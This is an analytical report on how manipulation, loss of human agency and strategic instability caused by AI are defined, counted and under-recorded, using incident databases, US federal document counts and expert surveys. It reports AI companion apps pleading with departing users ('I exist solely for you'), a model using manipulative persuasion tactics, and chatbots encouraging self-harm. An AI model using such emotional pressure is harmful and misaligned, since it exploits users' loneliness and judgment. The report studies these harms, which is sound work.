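# Evidence on Subtle AI Harms: Manipulation, Loss of Human Agency and Strategic Instability

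## What these harms are and where the evidence comes from

Of the many harms that researchers and governments attribute to artificial intelligence (AI), manipulation, loss of human agency and strategic instability leave especially few records. Roughly, manipulation means that software steers people without their noticing, loss of human agency means that people lose the habit or the power of deciding for themselves, and strategic instability means that rival states become more likely to misjudge one another. It is hard to tell how common these harms are or whether they are neglected, partly because the terms have no agreed meaning and partly because the usual records suit other kinds of harm.

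Some companion apps, which are chatbots sold as friends or partners, manipulate users who say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 1,200 goodbye messages to six popular apps, using another AI model to write the user's side of the chat. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies pressured the user to stay, with lines such as "You're leaving already?" or "I exist solely for you". The sixth, a wellness app, produced none. Users who stay longer because of such replies are unlikely to file a complaint.

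One example of lost agency is a doctor who looks less carefully for suspicious tissue after months of working with software that marks it. A patient whose tumour she misses has no way to know why. One study found that clinicians' rate of detecting tumours during colonoscopy was 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted work, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a digest of a large expert review on the law blog Inside Privacy.

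The example of strategic instability has to be partly hypothetical. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) recounts how, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early warning system falsely indicated an incoming American nuclear strike. The officer on duty had enough time to doubt the warning. Suppose that two rivals now install AI that processes radar and satellite data faster, and that each plans to respond sooner because the other can. An officer who receives a false warning would then have less time to doubt it, even though neither side has fired anything.

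Unlike layoffs or biased hiring, the harms in the earlier examples affect many people slightly or build up over a long time, with no single event or victim to report. When a call centre dismisses 200 people after buying a chatbot, the layoff has a date and a headcount, though people may argue about whether AI caused it. Bias is less obvious. If a hiring tool marks down women's applications, a rejected applicant may never learn that software marked her down, but the employer holds the scores, and an auditor can compare women's with men's.

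### Manipulation

Manipulation here means influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgment, usually without the person noticing. Almost every part of this definition is open to dispute, and changing it can change which cases count.

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) defend a narrower definition, in which manipulating someone means intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. Manipulation therefore differs from persuasion, which offers reasons the person can weigh, and from coercion, which removes every acceptable option but one, since both usually happen in the open. Deception is only one form of manipulation, because someone's fears or mental shortcuts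 can be exploited without giving them a false belief.

That definition fits a human manipulator well, but an AI system may influence people in ways nobody planned. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) address this case in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. They break manipulation into incentive, intent, covertness and harm, and find problems with each.

A system has an incentive to change a person's behaviour or beliefs when doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing the causal paths from the system's actions to its reward and checking whether any of them runs through the user's preferences. The standard example is a video recommender rewarded for viewing time. But a system may never act on such an incentive, because its data is limited or it was poorly trained.

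Intent is meant to close that gap. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if it behaves as though it were planning how a behaviour will serve some objective, a definition that makes no claim about a machine's inner life. One possible test is to change the situation so that a tactic stops working and see whether the system switches to another. There is no consensus on how to run such a test or what result would be enough. Without any intent requirement, though, a stray output from a system trying things at random would count as manipulation. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) proposes inferring intent instead from the designers, the product's purpose, the user or the foreseeable effects, much as negligence law does.

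Covertness looks easier, and Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. But a person may know that a chatbot is software without knowing what its maker trained it to achieve, and it is unclear which kind of ignorance should matter. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, object to relying on covertness at all, because guilt trips can work openly. Susser and colleagues argue that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one, so the target has faced only attempted manipulation. That argument does not fully fit chatbots. In an experiment with 1,161 people, De Freitas and colleagues found that even blatant tactics kept users typing after they had said goodbye, partly by making them angry.

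Accounts of manipulation also differ on what counts as harm. Carroll and colleagues discuss comparing how a person fares with the system to how they would have fared without it. This requires deciding whether "without" means using a rival app or no app, and who judges whether a change of opinion is harmful, since some systems, such as software that orders maths exercises, are meant to change what pupils believe. For Susser and colleagues the basic harm lies in the process, so even well-meant manipulation does some harm, though a larger benefit may sometimes justify it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates "process harm", the attempt to manipulate someone's reasoning, from "outcome harm", any damaging change in belief or behaviour that follows. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, prohibits manipulative techniques only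 when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

An invented conversation shows why these choices matter. A man has told his companion app that evenings are hard since his divorce. At eleven he types that he is going to bed. The app replies that evenings are lonely for it too, and that it has noticed something about him it would like to share. He stays for forty minutes, enjoys most of them, and is tired at work the next day. The company trained the model to lengthen sessions, but nobody there wrote instructions for how it should respond when users say goodbye.

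A strict definition of manipulation requires hidden influence, an exploited weakness, both incentive and intent, and harm to the person. The incentive is clear, and so is the weakness, since the man himself disclosed his loneliness. Whether the influence is hidden is debatable. He can read the plea, but he doesn't know that the model may have learned it because it keeps people online. To establish intent, someone would have to check, for example, whether such pleas go more often to users who have mentioned being alone, and stop when they no longer work. The harm is one short night of sleep, and he mostly liked the forty minutes he stayed. Someone applying the strict definition would therefore record no manipulation, or at most an unproven case. Manipulation would be recorded under a looser definition that requires only that the reply work on his loneliness instead of giving him a reason to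 stay.

The same choice moves published figures. De Freitas and colleagues counted every emotional tactic, open or hidden, which gave 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000 in the five apps. By their breakdown, about 58 of these held out something that the user would miss by leaving, as in "before you go, I want to say one more thing". That tactic has perhaps the best claim to being covert, because it passes for ordinary conversation. Count it alone and the rate falls from 37.4% to about 6%. (This is rough, since a guilt appeal can go unnoticed too.)

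How manipulative a model appears also depends on whether a study counts attempts or results. Akbulut and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, had a Gemini model argue one side of public policy questions with members of the public. When they told it to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one. When they gave it the covert goal without that instruction, 8.8% did. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often participants changed their beliefs or acted on them.

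### Loss of human agency

Loss of human agency means a decline in people's ability or power to form their own judgments and make their own decisions, alone or collectively. Manipulation can cause this loss, but the two are distinct. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a manipulated person can still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that manipulative technology deprives people of autonomy has to show it empirically. That seems right, and people can also lose agency without being manipulated. A doctor who stops looking for herself, for example, has lost some agency even though nobody tried to influence her.

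*Agency in the Age of AI* (Swarup, 2025) defines agency as the ability to choose one's own goals and make effective plans to achieve them. Swarup describes how an adversary could reduce a person's agency by blocking their actions, disrupting their planning, steering their choice of goals, convincing them that a goal is out of reach, corrupting the information behind their beliefs, or leaving them only bad options. Each of these can also happen without an adversary, which is the more useful point for studying AI.

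The loss can show up in a single decision, in a person's skills and habits, or in a society's control of its institutions. In a single decision, someone accepts an AI's wrong answer without the scrutiny they could have given it, which researchers call automation bias. A person's skills and habits erode when they can no longer do the work unaided, or no longer bother to, as the colonoscopy study suggests. A society loses control when public bodies and firms hand over decisions about credit, benefits or policing until officials and voters cannot in practice take them back. Swarup describes the risk as humanity gradually ceding control over its society and future. Evidence of loss at one level is only weak evidence of loss at the others, since people who accept a bad recommendation may still be as skilled as before.

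Delegating a decision doesn't in itself reduce a person's agency. Someone who lets software plan a route gives up very little if she can still overrule it, and Swarup stresses that tools also extend agency by widening what people can do. Showing a loss of agency therefore means establishing what the person or institution could decide before and whether they can still take the decision back.

### Strategic instability

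Strategic instability is a condition in which rival states have stronger reasons or more chances to escalate, strike first or misread each other. It can worsen for years without causing an incident.

*Out of the Loop Again* takes two definitions of strategic stability from *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). In the narrow sense, stability means that no country has an incentive to attempt a disarming nuclear first strike. In the broad sense, it means that nuclear-armed states are not in military conflict with one another. Observers can count breaches of stability in the broad sense, such as the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan, in which AI played no part. The narrow sense is closer to what people fear from AI, but outsiders cannot inspect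 the war plans and private calculations that would show whether a country has such an incentive.

It is also unclear whether AI increases or reduces strategic stability. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites the argument that AI shortens the time for decisions, and that opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signals that rivals rely on in a crisis. It also cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because humans have less control over them, which might both strengthen deterrence and make a crisis more dangerous. By contrast, *Out of the Loop Again* notes that AI could make early warning less likely to miss a real attack, which would make a surprise strike less likely to succeed and so less tempting. Few facts are available to settle the question. When the 2020 study came out, SIPRI quoted its lead author as saying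 that nuclear-armed states had not been transparent about AI in their nuclear forces, and that answers about how they would adopt it could only be speculative.

### Kinds of evidence

Much of the public evidence on AI harms comes from incident databases, which collect reports of events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. The AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, uses media reports. The AIAAIC Repository also uses court records and research, and it covers algorithms and automation as well as AI. It contains more than 1,500 incidents and issues, based on an estimated 10,000 or more reports, according to *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a third database, the AI Incidents Monitor,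 which uses news reports. All of them depend on someone noticing a harm and writing about it, so they are more likely to capture a wrongful arrest than a gradual loss of skill.

The databases also use different categories. The scheme that Abercrombie and colleagues designed for AIAAIC has an entry for "autonomy/agency loss", but it combines coercion and manipulation in a single "coercion/manipulation" entry under psychological harm, although Susser and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues distinguish the two. The wording of that entry also requires the influence to be covert. Counts of manipulation from different databases are therefore not comparable until someone re-sorts the cases.

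Experiments compare people who encounter AI influence with people who don't, as Akbulut and colleagues did with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Experiments can establish causation, but the stakes are low because research ethics rules out inflicting real harm. Usage logs record what people and systems typed. Researchers can use them to measure exposure, which is the number of people, conversations or decisions in which a harm could have occurred. De Freitas and colleagues searched 20,810 logged conversations on the wellness app Flourish and found a farewell in 11.5% of them, so a tactic that works only at goodbyes could not have worked in the rest.

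Surveys ask people what they have noticed or felt, so they are poorly suited to detecting influence that works by going unnoticed. Carroll and colleagues add that asking people whether a system changed them can itself lead them to say yes. Company filings tell investors about risks to the business, and the rule of financial materiality requires a company to disclose a risk only if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Simulations can test situations that nobody would create for real. *AI Arms and Influence*, for example, had AI models manage simulated nuclear crises.

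Expert panels weigh the other kinds of evidence together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), also the source of the colonoscopy figure above, drew on more than 100 experts and on nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It has sections on manipulation and on human autonomy, but none on relations between nuclear powers. Its stated purpose is to help governments with an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

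### The MIT list of risk types

Comparing how much attention different harms receive requires a common list of categories. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and partner institutions, built one in *The AI Risk Repository*. They extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorted those they could classify into seven domains and 24 subdomains, or risk types. A risk may belong to more than one type.

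| Harm | Where it falls in the MIT list |
|---|---|
| Biased hiring | 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation |
| Layoffs | 6.2 Increased inequality and decline in employment quality |
| Loss of human agency | 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy; partly 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use |
| Manipulation | Split over 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation; 5.1; 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals; 7.2 Dangerous capabilities |
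| Strategic instability | No type of its own; partly 6.4 Competitive dynamics |

Loss of agency fits the list fairly well, although a doctor's unchecked trust in software could go under 5.1 or 5.2. Manipulation is spread across several categories because the list separates cases by who manipulates and why. State propaganda belongs in 4.1, a romance scam in 4.3, and an AI system that manipulates people for its own ends in 7.1. The companion app that pleads at bedtime is neither propaganda nor fraud and has no obvious place. The nearest fit is 5.1, which mentions emotional dependence and the exploitation of trust by malicious actors.

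Strategic instability is covered least well. Slattery and colleagues define competitive dynamics as a race among developers or "state-like actors" that makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. That definition covers two chatbot companies rushing out products, but not two nuclear powers with well-tested warning software that each leave the other less time to think. The types for weapons (4.2) and for interactions among several AI systems (7.6) might cover parts of the problem.

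These boundaries strongly affect counts. The AI Incident Database shows 988 incidents that an automatic process sorted using an older version of the list, which had 23 types. It places 193 under "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation" and 115 under unfair discrimination. The 193 also include plagiarism, impersonation and humiliating sexual images, so these counts don't show that manipulation is better recorded than bias. Five of the seven domains account for 948 incidents, which leaves at most 40 for the other two, human-computer interaction and socioeconomic harm. Those two domains cover overreliance, lost agency and competitive dynamics, as well as layoffs.

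## Testing whether these harms are neglected

People who call manipulation, loss of human agency or strategic instability neglected usually mean that these harms get less attention than bias or job loss. This can be checked by counting how much attention each harm gets in bills, incident reports, published lists of risks and experts' ratings. A later section covers companies' disclosures. The counts only partly support the claim. In US federal documents about AI, loss of agency gets less attention than bias but more than job loss. Manipulation gets more than bias if it is counted in the same category as fraud. The available categories fit strategic instability too poorly to give an answer.

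### Counting US federal documents

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, counted how many of 684 US federal documents on AI address each of the 24 risk types in the MIT list. The documents include bills, laws, executive orders and agency papers whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

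The scores come from the MIT AI Governance Map, a project of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which used an AI model to score each document from 1 to 3 on every risk type. A score of 1 means the document does not mention the risk. A score of 2 means it mentions the risk briefly, in a few sentences at most, with no specific measures. A score of 3, or "good coverage", means it sets out measures against the risk with clear procedures, which usually takes at least a paragraph.

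A bill on medical software would score 2 on overreliance if it warned in one line that doctors may defer to the software too readily. It would score 3 if it also required hospitals to test their doctors without the software each year and explained how to do so. The document has to address the risk itself, so a bill that creates an oversight board does not count as covering "governance failure" unless it explains how such a board might fail.

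Hung and colleagues then calculate breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that mention a risk (a score of 2 or 3). Depth is the share of those documents that score 3. For discrimination, 87 documents mention the risk, a breadth of 12.7%, and 37 of them set out concrete measures, a depth of 42.5%.

| Risk type | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with concrete measures | Depth |
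|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 16.3% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 62 | 38.8% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 19.0% | 50 | 38.5% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 42.5% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 | 12.0% | 24 | 29.3% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 9.4% | 16 | 25.0% |
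| Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | 36 | 5.3% | 7 | 19.4% |

Loss of agency is mentioned in 64 documents, compared with 87 for discrimination. The gap is wider for documents that contain concrete measures, at 16 compared with 37. Inequality and job quality gets less attention than either, with 36 documents mentioning it and 7 containing measures. The claim that loss of agency is neglected therefore holds in comparison with bias, but not in comparison with job loss. All three risks get much less attention than the security of AI systems, which 332 documents mention.

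The comparison with bias is less solid than it looks, because the MIT list has a second type for bias, "unequal performance across groups" (84 mentions, 32 with measures), and overreliance is arguably a second type for lost agency. Adding the counts in each pair would double-count documents that mention both types, but the counts still give upper and lower limits. Between 87 and 171 documents mention some form of bias, and between 82 and 146 mention lost agency or overreliance, so either could be ahead on mentions. On concrete measures, the ranges are 37 to 69 for bias and 24 to 40 for agency, so bias is very probably still ahead.

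Loss of agency has more mentions and more documents with concrete measures than job loss, even when job loss is combined with the devaluation of human effort, the other type that touches on work. Devaluation has 16 mentions and no documents with concrete measures, so the two work-related types together have at most 52 mentions and still 7 documents with measures.

Manipulation appears to get a lot of attention, since the type that includes fraud has nearly twice as many mentions as discrimination. This figure is in some doubt because Hung and colleagues swap the official MIT list's numbers for fraud and cyberattacks, and their appendix prints the description of cyberattacks beside the fraud label. If the labels are wrong and the descriptions right, the fraud figures would be 112 mentions and 48 documents with measures, which are still higher than the figures for discrimination.

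A more serious problem is that nobody has separated manipulation from the rest of this mixed category, so a bill against faked pornography counts the same as one against chatbots that exploit loneliness. The disinformation type is also mixed, since it includes surveillance. The type closest to manipulation by an AI system pursuing its own goals has 38 mentions and 10 documents with measures, and some of these may not concern manipulation.

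The companion app that pleads with users at bedtime fits best under overreliance. That category has slightly fewer mentions than discrimination and about two thirds as many documents with measures. Many of those documents presumably concern other kinds of overreliance, such as trusting software in an emergency, so manipulation by ordinary commercial products could be neglected even though overreliance as a whole is not.

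Competitive dynamics, the nearest match for strategic instability, has the most mentions in the table and the lowest depth. But that type concerns races to release unsafe systems, so its figures are weak evidence that the documents address the risk of nuclear rivals misreading each other. Risks from several AI systems interacting, which might also matter in a crisis, appear in only 9 documents, one of which has concrete measures. Hung and colleagues note that some national security documents may be secret and so missing from AGORA, and much of a government's thinking about nuclear warning systems is probably in secret documents.

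The full governance map includes more than 1,000 documents, some from outside the United States. The five risk types covered by the fewest documents are AI welfare, risks from interacting systems, the devaluation of human effort, the concentration of power and environmental harm. Loss of agency is not among them, and neither is any of the types that include manipulation. This is a weak independent check, though, because most of the documents are American and the same model scored them.

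### How the document counts can mislead

The first reason for caution is that a language model did the scoring. According to CSET, researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, and then ran it on more than 950. Loss of agency appears in 9% of federal documents, so a random six would contain, on average, fewer than one that mentions it. The researchers may have picked documents that cover more risks, but the test still can't have shown much about how well the model recognises this one. A systematic validation study was still under way when the Initiative published its snapshot of 23 March 2026.

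The MIT AI Risk Initiative also warns that the scores show only broad patterns, and that the model tends to find coverage where a document merely uses the language of governance. This tendency could affect the scores for loss of agency more than those for discrimination. Many AI policies call for "human oversight" or "human review", often to guard against errors. The model might count such a clause as a measure against loss of agency even if the drafters did not intend it as one. If so, 64 and 16 are too high, and the gap with discrimination is wider than the table suggests.

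The lead over job loss depends on few documents, 16 against 7, so a handful of errors in the same direction could remove it. One person could check this comparison by hand in a few days, because there are at most 23 documents to read and the map lets users look up the scores of individual documents.

Hung and colleagues also include proposals and count every document once, so a bill that never came to a vote counts as much as an executive order in force. They call the result a measure of "documentary attention", which seems right, because it is reasonable evidence of what federal officials and legislators write about but poor evidence of what the law requires. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) extended the map to record each document's legislative status, so a reader can repeat the count with enacted documents alone. Whether a law that covers a harm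 protects anyone is a separate question, discussed later.

AGORA mostly leaves out laws that apply to AI without being about it. This omission probably distorts the comparison more than any other, because such laws cover some harms far more than others. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination in employment, whether a manager or a program rejects the applicant. The WARN Act of 1988 requires larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs, whatever the cause. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive commercial practices, which could include some manipulation by chatbots. It is hard to name a federal law of similar weight that addresses people losing the skill or habit of deciding for themselves.

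If that is right, leaving out general law makes federal attention to bias and jobs look smaller than it is, and affects the figures for agency less. A fuller count would then widen the gap between bias and agency, and might erase agency's lead over job loss. That lead was found in documents that deal specifically with AI, and the evidence does not support quoting it as a finding about American policy in general. The count also excludes state and local law.

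### Counting incidents

News coverage offers a different test, since journalists and the people who submit reports to incident databases choose their subjects differently from legislators. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) collected 499 incidents involving AI that generates text, images, audio or video from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Two of the researchers read the reports, labeled each incident with up to two harms, and discussed disagreements until they agreed.

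*Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li and Bickersteth's slide presentation of the same work, lists the count for each harm. Loss of autonomy or agency appears once, as do over-reliance, addiction and job loss. Coercion or manipulation appears 4 times, stereotyping 12 times and financial loss 52 times. The counts for the study's twelve broad categories add up to 802 because many incidents have two harms, so percentages should use the total of 499 incidents. Stereotyping appears in 2.4% of incidents, manipulation in 0.8% and loss of agency in 0.2%.

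These figures seem to support the claim that subtle harms are neglected compared with bias, but again not compared with job loss. Layoffs are far easier to notice than lost agency, yet they are no more common in this dataset, probably because people treat them as business news and do not submit them as AI incidents. A harm can therefore have a low count because the records were never meant to cover it, even when it is easy to see.

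The study's category names can also mislead. "Autonomy" is the largest of the twelve categories, with 178 incidents, but only one of them is a case of lost agency. Of the rest, 108 are impersonation or identity theft, and 69 are violations of copyright or of people's rights over their own image and voice.

The boundary matters even more for manipulation. A separate harm, political manipulation or interference, has 95 incidents, mostly deepfakes about politicians, voters or current events. A voter taken in by a fake video has arguably been manipulated under the definition used here, because the video works only if the voter does not realize it is fake. Including those cases raises the manipulation count from 4 to as many as 99, or from a third of the stereotyping count to about eight times it.

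The total for loss of agency could rise in a similar way. Li and Bickersteth count 19 incidents under loss of creativity or critical thinking. Treating lost critical thinking as lost agency could bring the total to as many as 20, more than the total for stereotyping. That would probably be too generous, since lost creativity is a different thing and a single news story can seldom show that anyone has become worse at thinking.

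Two of the study's rules also affect the comparison. When an incident had more than two harms, the researchers kept only the two most severe, judged by how many people each harm affected and how badly. A slight loss of agency would therefore be left out if the same incident had two more severe harms. When a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, the researchers assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong.

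The restriction to generative AI lowers the figure for bias too. Most software that scores job applicants or borrowers produces no text or images, so it falls outside the study. The earlier figure of 115 incidents of unfair discrimination gives a better idea of how much bias gets recorded, because it comes from the full AI Incident Database, which covers all kinds of AI.

Li and colleagues say that harms which accumulate over time are unlikely to appear in either database, because both define an incident as a single event. Finding one case of lost agency is therefore about what we would expect whether the harm is rare or widespread. The count is fair evidence that lost agency gets little attention in incident databases, but it is almost no evidence of how often people lose it.

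### Counting risk frameworks

Researchers' published frameworks, meaning their lists and classifications of AI risks, show which risks they pay attention to. But in an early version of the MIT repository, the average framework named only about a third of the risk types. The absence of loss of agency from any one framework, even a well-known one, is therefore weak evidence that researchers have overlooked the problem.

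A better method is to count how many frameworks name each risk. In the 2026 version, Slattery and colleagues report that 7% of the frameworks (about five of 74 documents) mention risks from interacting AI systems and 3% (about two) mention AI welfare. Their database is public, so anyone can make the same count for loss of agency and for discrimination. Counting frameworks is better than counting individual entries because a framework that splits discrimination into ten varieties would otherwise count ten times.

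The MIT list has no type for strategic instability, which shows that general lists of AI risks rarely treat the subject separately. Specialists in nuclear weapons may still have written about it at length in work that the list does not cover. Slattery and colleagues were looking for broad classifications, so they excluded documents about a single category of risk. A study devoted to AI and nuclear stability, such as SIPRI's, would fall outside their search.

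### Comparing attention with expert concern

A harm that gets less attention than bias may still get as much as it deserves, so a count needs a standard for how much attention is enough. One possible standard is expert opinion. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to rate the 24 MIT risk types. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's ratings and reasons before revising their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all.

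Each expert rated the severity of only those risks they claimed to know about. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), according to how likely each level seemed over the next five years. An expert who put 20 points on "minor", 50 on "substantial" and 30 on "severe" would give the risk a score of 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.1. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the collapse of democracy worldwide.

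The experts did this once for "business as usual", with no new measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", with cost-effective ones. Saeri and colleagues give average severity scores for the five highest risks and plot the others as curves, so the other risks can score no higher than the fifth, at 3.44. With mitigations, every risk still had at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and only five stayed above 10%.

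| Risk type | Experts who claimed expertise | Severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49, level with two others at the top | 7% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | 3.44 or lower | 11% |
| Loss of human agency | 127 | 3.44 or lower | 5% to 10% |
| Unfair discrimination | 100 | 3.44 or lower | 5% to 10% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 111 | 3.44 or lower, ranked 20th | 5% to 10% |

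Comparing these ratings with the federal documents suggests that job loss is the stronger candidate for neglect. Inequality and unemployment is one of the five risks that stayed above 10%, and it has the fewest documents of the seven types compared earlier. Competitive dynamics is a mixed case. It is near the top for severity, with experts giving it a 16.6% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. It is also near the top for mentions, but few of the documents that mention it propose anything concrete. The ratings do not establish whether loss of agency deserves more or less attention than discrimination.

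However, the severity scale may well be unfair to loss of agency. It describes harm in ten areas, including physical injury, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. One area, "differential treatment", runs from noticeable bias to global systemic oppression, so experts on discrimination had descriptions that fit their subject. No area covers lost skill or judgment, so experts on loss of agency had to rate it in terms of something else, perhaps civil rights or democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may be easier to picture for security threats than for gradual social change.

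Another question in the same survey gives some support to that suspicion. All the experts, whatever their field, could choose up to three risks that worried them most. Overreliance ranked 8th, although it ranked 20th for severity. The scale may have missed something the experts cared about, or people outside the field may find overreliance more alarming than specialists do. Disinformation and influence ranked third, chosen by 22.1%, which fits the fairly large number of federal documents that mention it.

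One could subtract attention from concern to get a single score for neglect. Hung and colleagues do something similar for sectors of the economy, using the same panel's ratings of how vulnerable each sector is. They convert a rating *v* on the five-point scale to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula (*v* − 1)/4, then subtract the share of documents on a risk that mention the sector. For example, finance gets the top rating, 5, for vulnerability to fraud, which converts to 1. Since 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, the gap is about 0.8.

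However, the formula produces a gap for almost every sector. Experts rate most sectors above 2.5, which converts to about 0.38, and few sectors appear in that large a share of the documents. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this and use the scores only to rank sectors against one another. Applied to risk types, the same subtraction would make loss of agency look neglected, along with discrimination and nearly every other risk.

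Different experts rated different risks, so even a ranking of the risks needs care. The 66 experts on inequality and the 127 on loss of agency may not have been equally pessimistic. Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The difference between 11% for unemployment and at most 10% for loss of agency could easily come from who answered. The estimates are also uncertain, with a range of 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics under business as usual.

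## How a harm reaches the public record or fails to

Li and colleagues found one case of lost agency among 499 incidents. The harm may be rare, or nearly all cases may drop out before anyone enters them in a database. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a database as a funnel with six stages, and a case that fails at any stage never becomes an entry. The harm has to be detectable (detection), and someone has to recognise it as a failure of AI (attribution). Someone has to make a record that survives (recording), and the record has to reach a person who reports it (disclosure). A database then has to pick up the report (capture), and the report has to fit that database's definition of an incident (scope).

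### How the losses multiply

The share of real cases of a harm that end up in a given record is the reporting rate. It equals the six pass rates multiplied together:

reporting rate = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅ × *p*₆

*p*₁ is the share of all cases that pass the detection stage, *p*₂ is the share of those that pass the attribution stage, and so on. If half of the remaining cases pass each stage, the reporting rate is 0.5⁶, or 1 in 64. If 90% pass each stage, it is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. If two equally common harms had these pass rates, the database would contain about 34 times as many cases of the second as of the first.

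Losing cases at each stage can also distort the record of a single type of harm. Suppose chatbots manipulate 1,000 people. Of these cases, 100 are dramatic and have a 90% chance of passing each of the six stages, while the other 900 are quiet and have a 50% chance at each stage. The database would end up with about 53 dramatic cases and 14 quiet ones. A reader would conclude that about four in five cases are dramatic, when the true figure is one in ten.

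If no harms get through one of the six stages, improving the other five will not bring any into the public record. For example, a database that accepts only sudden events would still exclude a gradual loss of skill among doctors, even if better tests of their unaided skill detected it.

A study of chatbots and self-harm by Mengesha and colleagues gives some idea of the total loss, though they do not estimate the pass rates. They estimate that in 2025 AI systems encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million conversations with US users. When they searched the OECD's monitor, they found three individual cases from that year. The gap is very large, even though the 4 million is a rough extrapolation from figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT and most of those conversations probably led to no injury that a journalist could have reported.

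### Four harms at each stage

The table below compares a hiring tool that marks down women's applications, a call centre that dismisses 200 people after buying a chatbot, a companion app that sends pleading messages to a lonely user at bedtime, and a doctor who looks less carefully for tumours after months of working with software. The ratings are rough judgements of how easily a typical case gets through each stage.

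| Stage | Biased hiring tool | AI-related layoff | Manipulative chatbot | Slow loss of skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Mixed | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Attribution to AI | Mixed | Hard | Mixed | Hard |
| Recording | Easy | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Disclosure | Mixed | Mixed | Hard | Hard |
| Capture | Mixed | Hard | Mixed | Hard |
| Scope | Easy | Mixed | Mixed | Hard |

The layoff is the easiest to detect, because the employer has to tell the people it dismisses. Bias usually takes an auditor to detect. The companion app's user enjoyed most of his forty extra minutes and has no reason to think that anything happened to him. The doctor's decline is slow, and no single missed tumour reveals it, since doctors missed some before they had the software. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, describe harms that spread over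 thousands of people and are "potentially unobservable at the individual level". Loss of skill is often like that, and may only become visible when someone averages over many doctors and months.

Attributing a harm to an AI system requires a claim about what would have happened without it, and Paeth and colleagues note that this sometimes can't be known. For the hiring tool, an auditor can get close to an answer by changing only the applicant's sex on an application and having the tool score it again. Nobody can rerun the doctor's year without the software, and her results may also have worsened because she was tired or had more patients. The chatbot case falls between these two, because the chatbot plainly wrote the plea but the man might have stayed up without it.

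In the chatbot case, recording is the only easy stage, since the company usually has the whole conversation on file. Paeth and colleagues warn, however, that logs can lack the relevant details and that someone can destroy or corrupt them. Lost skill is the hardest harm to record. If nobody tested the doctor before the software arrived, investigators have no earlier result to compare with a later one, and they cannot create one afterwards.

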